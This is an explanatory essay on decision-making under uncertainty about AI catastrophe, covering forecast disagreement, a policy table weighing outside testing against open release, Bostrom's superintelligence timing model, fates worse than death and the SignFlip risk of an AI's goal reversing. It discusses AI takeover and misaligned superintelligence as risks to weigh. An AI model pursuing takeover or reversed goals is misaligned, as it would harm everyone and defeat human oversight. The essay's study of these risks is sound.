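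The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this distinction. Someone who knew the future would also put the probability of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and actual forecasters disagree widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree.

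The AI Futures Project also warns against treating an uncertain danger as if it were safe. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and correctly expected a pandemic. Others thought that the world rarely changes that fast and that the forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. One example chosen afterwards doesn't show that alarming extrapolations are usually correct, and the project also mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But people could have prepared for a pandemic before anyone had proved it was coming.

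### Choices that hold across a range

Someone who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and represent it as a set of distributions. If one option is better than the alternative under every distribution in the set, the person can choose it without deciding which distribution is right. If the better option depends on the distribution, the person needs more evidence or a further rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

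An invented example shows both situations. A government is considering two policies. Outside testing of AI models would reduce the chance of an AI takeover and the chance of permanent rule by a small group, each by a twentieth of its current level. The testing costs as much as a 0.2-point increase in the chance of disaster. Requiring companies to release their strongest models openly would spread power more widely and reduce the chance of rule by a few by a third, but make AI harder to control and raise the chance of a takeover by a fifth. The government considers both disasters equally bad. The table shows how many percentage points of disaster each policy prevents, after costs:

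| Chance of AI takeover | Chance of rule by a few | Outside testing | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| 10% | 12% | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| 30% | 12% | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 12% | +3.4 | −8.0 |

Testing is worthwhile in every row, and would be as long as the two dangers add up to more than 4%. Open release helps in the first two rows and does harm in the others, but the government doesn't need exact probabilities to decide on it either. Open release is worthwhile if a takeover is less than five thirds as likely as rule by a few, so a rough idea of how the two dangers compare may be enough.

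Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour policies that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. They treat open releases separately, because these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial agreement on policy priorities between the two views, despite fundamental disagreement about where AI is heading.

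Such agreement may not be enough if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is large. In the last row of the table, outside testing is clearly worth having, but it reduces the combined danger only from 72% to about 68%. Requiring a policy to make sense at every estimate in the range effectively rules out anything expensive, because it wouldn't make sense at the lowest estimate.

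A single average can also hide important information. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several powers of ten. Suppose one person is confident that the risk is 10%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. Both estimates average 10%, so the two people might choose the same policy if they had to decide today. But the second person would gain much more from research that could show which figure is right before they decide.

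Ranges don't help much when nobody knows whether a policy would do more good or harm, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. If a policy's unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out and can be ignored. The problem is harder when there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. In the third row of the table, suppose open release might raise the chance of a takeover by anything from zero to two fifths. Its effect could then be anywhere from +4 to −8 points, even though the probabilities of both disasters are fixed.

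Pausing AI development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less cautious countries or to the military, or computers might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A more accurate probability of doom would not tell a government how likely each of these outcomes is.

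### When a calculation leaves an outcome out

Bostrom's paper also shows how much a decision can depend on which outcomes people count. He considers when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people alive today will live. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone will eventually die without it.

His simplest model has three outcomes. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If it arrives and goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

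(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is much lower:

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, or *x* < 33%

The 97% limit comes partly from using an average. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's more detailed models give later years less weight and let safety research reduce the risk while people wait. In one of them, people discount the future by 3% a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. According to the appendix in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch then depends on the initial risk:

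| Risk if people launched now | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 5% | Immediately |
| 20% | After 2.6 years |
| 50% | After 11.3 years |
| 80% | After 15.8 years |

Well-informed people disagree about the risk by at least this much, so they can't use the model to decide whether to hurry or wait a decade. But the range still rules out some choices. For instance, if these assumptions are right, nobody in the table should want to wait 50 years.

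A commenter on the forum version objected that the model leaves out a fourth outcome, in which AI makes life worse than death. The commenter thinks many narrowly failed attempts at alignment would end this way, but is most worried about powerful people aligning AI to themselves and dominating everyone else forever. Under the three-way division, such domination is a human victory rather than a near miss, but both it and the narrow failures could change the calculation.

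The commenter gave no numbers, but adding the outcome to Bostrom's simplest model is easy. Let *s* be the chance that people spend 1,400 years in a life worse than death, and let *w* be how many good years it takes to make up for one year of that life. Launching is now worthwhile only if:

(1 − *x* − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × *w* × 1,400 > 40

Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%. In Bostrom's original model, launching is clearly worthwhile. With the fourth outcome included, launching stops being worthwhile once *w* rises above the level in this table:

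| Chance of a life worse than death | Highest *w* at which launching is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 2.9 |

Someone who thinks a year of torture cancels out a hundred good years should therefore reject the launch even if the chance of such a future is only 1%. Someone who thinks it cancels out five good years should accept the launch at a 10% chance but reject it at 20%.

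It is unclear how likely such a future is. Another commenter thinks most powerful people are selfish rather than cruel, and expects a dictator to provide a luxurious utopia whose residents have been brainwashed into gratitude. When asked for details, the critic suggested forced wars and selective breeding but admitted to having nothing specific in mind, and so hasn't shown that Bostrom's conclusion is wrong. But leaving the outcome out of the estimate gives it a probability of zero, which is even harder to defend than a rough guess.

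The omission also affects how the model accounts for people who survive a failure of alignment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. This reasoning counts survival under a misaligned AI as a benefit, but in a near miss like MisconfiguredMinds, survival might be a harm.

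Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. One reader thought that fates worse than death belonged to this group, but added that people already worry about their political enemies winning forever, which is not an exotic concern. Bostrom told readers that he does not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered and sees it as one possible part of a more complex view. Häggström objects to the standpoint because many people care about future generations and not just their own lifespans. He thinks most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse.

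### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If an outcome is good or bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can dominate a decision. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim from 2013 that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. We can work backwards to the size of the future this assumes:

100 million lives ÷ 0.00000001 = 10¹⁶ lives

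With ten million billion lives at stake, almost any effect on the risk of extinction seems to outweigh everything else a government does. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such a claim literally.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They also worry about larger probabilities, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But 1% isn't tiny, and most people would sensibly refuse to board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. The comparison fits the worst kinds of near miss much better than it fits AI takeover in general.

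Tomasik's one-in-a-million threshold for SignFlip, in which an error reverses an AI's goal, is a good example. Suppose we are deciding whether to give an AI a concern for preventing suffering. Let *M* be the most suffering that the future could contain, and suppose that by default it will contain a share *d* of that. If the concern works as intended, it prevents all the default suffering, *dM*. If its sign flips, which happens with probability *q*, the AI creates the maximum instead and adds (1 − *d*)*M*. The expected reduction in suffering is:

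(1 − *q*) × *dM* − *q* × (1 − *d*)*M* = (*d* − *q*)*M*

The concern does more good than harm only if *q* is smaller than *d*. Tomasik gets his threshold by setting *d* to one millionth, purely for illustration.

For an AI that tries to create happiness, the same method gives nearly the opposite answer. Suppose the default future contains a millionth of all the happiness that could exist. If the AI succeeds, it creates almost all the rest. If its goal flips, it can destroy only the original millionth. Creating the AI is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a flip is below 99.9999%. Suffering is different because the default future is already close to the best case, so an AI could make it only slightly better but vastly worse.

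The threshold depends on several assumptions:

- **Only suffering counts.** If an AI that shares human values would also create a great deal of happiness, someone who cares about both could accept a higher risk of a flip.
- **Success prevents all the default suffering.** If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold falls to about one in ten million.
- **A flipped AI creates the maximum.** If it creates only a thousandth of that, the threshold rises to one in a thousand.
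- **The default is a millionth.** If it is one in ten thousand, so is the threshold.

The last assumption is especially shaky because *d* is an average over possible futures, and may depend mostly on very unlikely ones. Suppose there is a one in ten thousand chance that something other than SignFlip, such as a war between AIs, fills the universe with suffering. Then *d* is at least one in ten thousand. If an AI that cared about suffering would prevent this, making the AI care would be worthwhile even at a flip probability 100 times Tomasik's threshold. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

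Tomasik doesn't rely on the calculation. He suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive among people who can study these questions, and more concern in society would probably produce more researchers who study them. He is less sure that developers should write this concern explicitly into an AI's goals.

People who distrust this kind of reasoning have proposed several ways to limit it. One is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how people divide up the risks. A thousand independent dangers, each with a one in two million chance of happening, would all fall below the cut-off, even though the chance of at least one happening is about one in 2,000. Another is to limit how good or bad any outcome can count as being. This stops enormous numbers from dominating every decision, but it can imply that when things are already terrible,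 making them a billion times worse hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for evidence before multiplying anything. That would rule out SignFlip as a basis for policy, since its probability isn't based on data or a model.

Demanding evidence doesn't make it safe to assume that a probability is tiny, though. Suppose an engineer calculates that a system has a one in a million chance of failing disastrously, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, and in that case the chance of failure is 1%. The overall chance is:

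(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

This is one in ten thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's similar point that the chance of error in an assessment often dominates when probabilities are low and stakes are high. They add that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, so in practice the final figure will always be a guess. By the same reasoning, a confident claim that SignFlip is less likely than one in a million is also a guess.

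### When a speculative outcome merits work

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) proposes three conditions that a risk must meet before it is worth working on. It must be severe enough, have "some reasonable probability", and be possible to make less likely or less bad. A risk has to meet each condition separately, so enormous severity can't make up for a negligible probability. This rules out Pascal's wager arguments without requiring an exact estimate, although Sotala and Gloor don't say how high a reasonable probability is.

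They argue that suffering risks meet all three. The case for severity is the strongest. Many people think some lives are worse than death. In one study of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority said this about being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed. Nearly every moral view gives some weight to preventing suffering, though they differ on how much happiness could make up for it.

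Sotala and Gloor describe possible causes of suffering but don't estimate its probability. Some psychologists think that fear and anger prompt specific reactions, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. A superintelligence that needed obedient workers might therefore control them with pain and have less use for joy. Sotala and Gloor also give reasons for optimism. People tend to be lazy rather than cruel, so they may abandon harmful practices such as factory farming once something cheaper comes along. If anyone devotes resources to creating intense pleasure or intense suffering as efficiently as possible, even a slight preference for kindness could lead to more pleasure than suffering.

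These arguments show that vast suffering could happen without anyone wanting it, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably object that the arguments don't show how likely it is. Whether a risk meets the second condition therefore depends partly on what someone proposes to do about it. Sotala and Gloor favour work that reduces either the risk of extinction or the risk of vast suffering without increasing the other, because people with different values can support it. Ordinary alignment research may sometimes qualify, and some safeguards may help specifically against suffering.

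SignFlip is clearly so severe that even a very small chance of it justifies the simple precautions described earlier, which can reduce the risk and take engineers little time. OpenAI's accident in 2019 shows that reversed rewards do happen. Removing an AI's concern for suffering would also protect against SignFlip, but it would give up whatever good that concern might do, so justifying it would require a much better estimate than anyone has.
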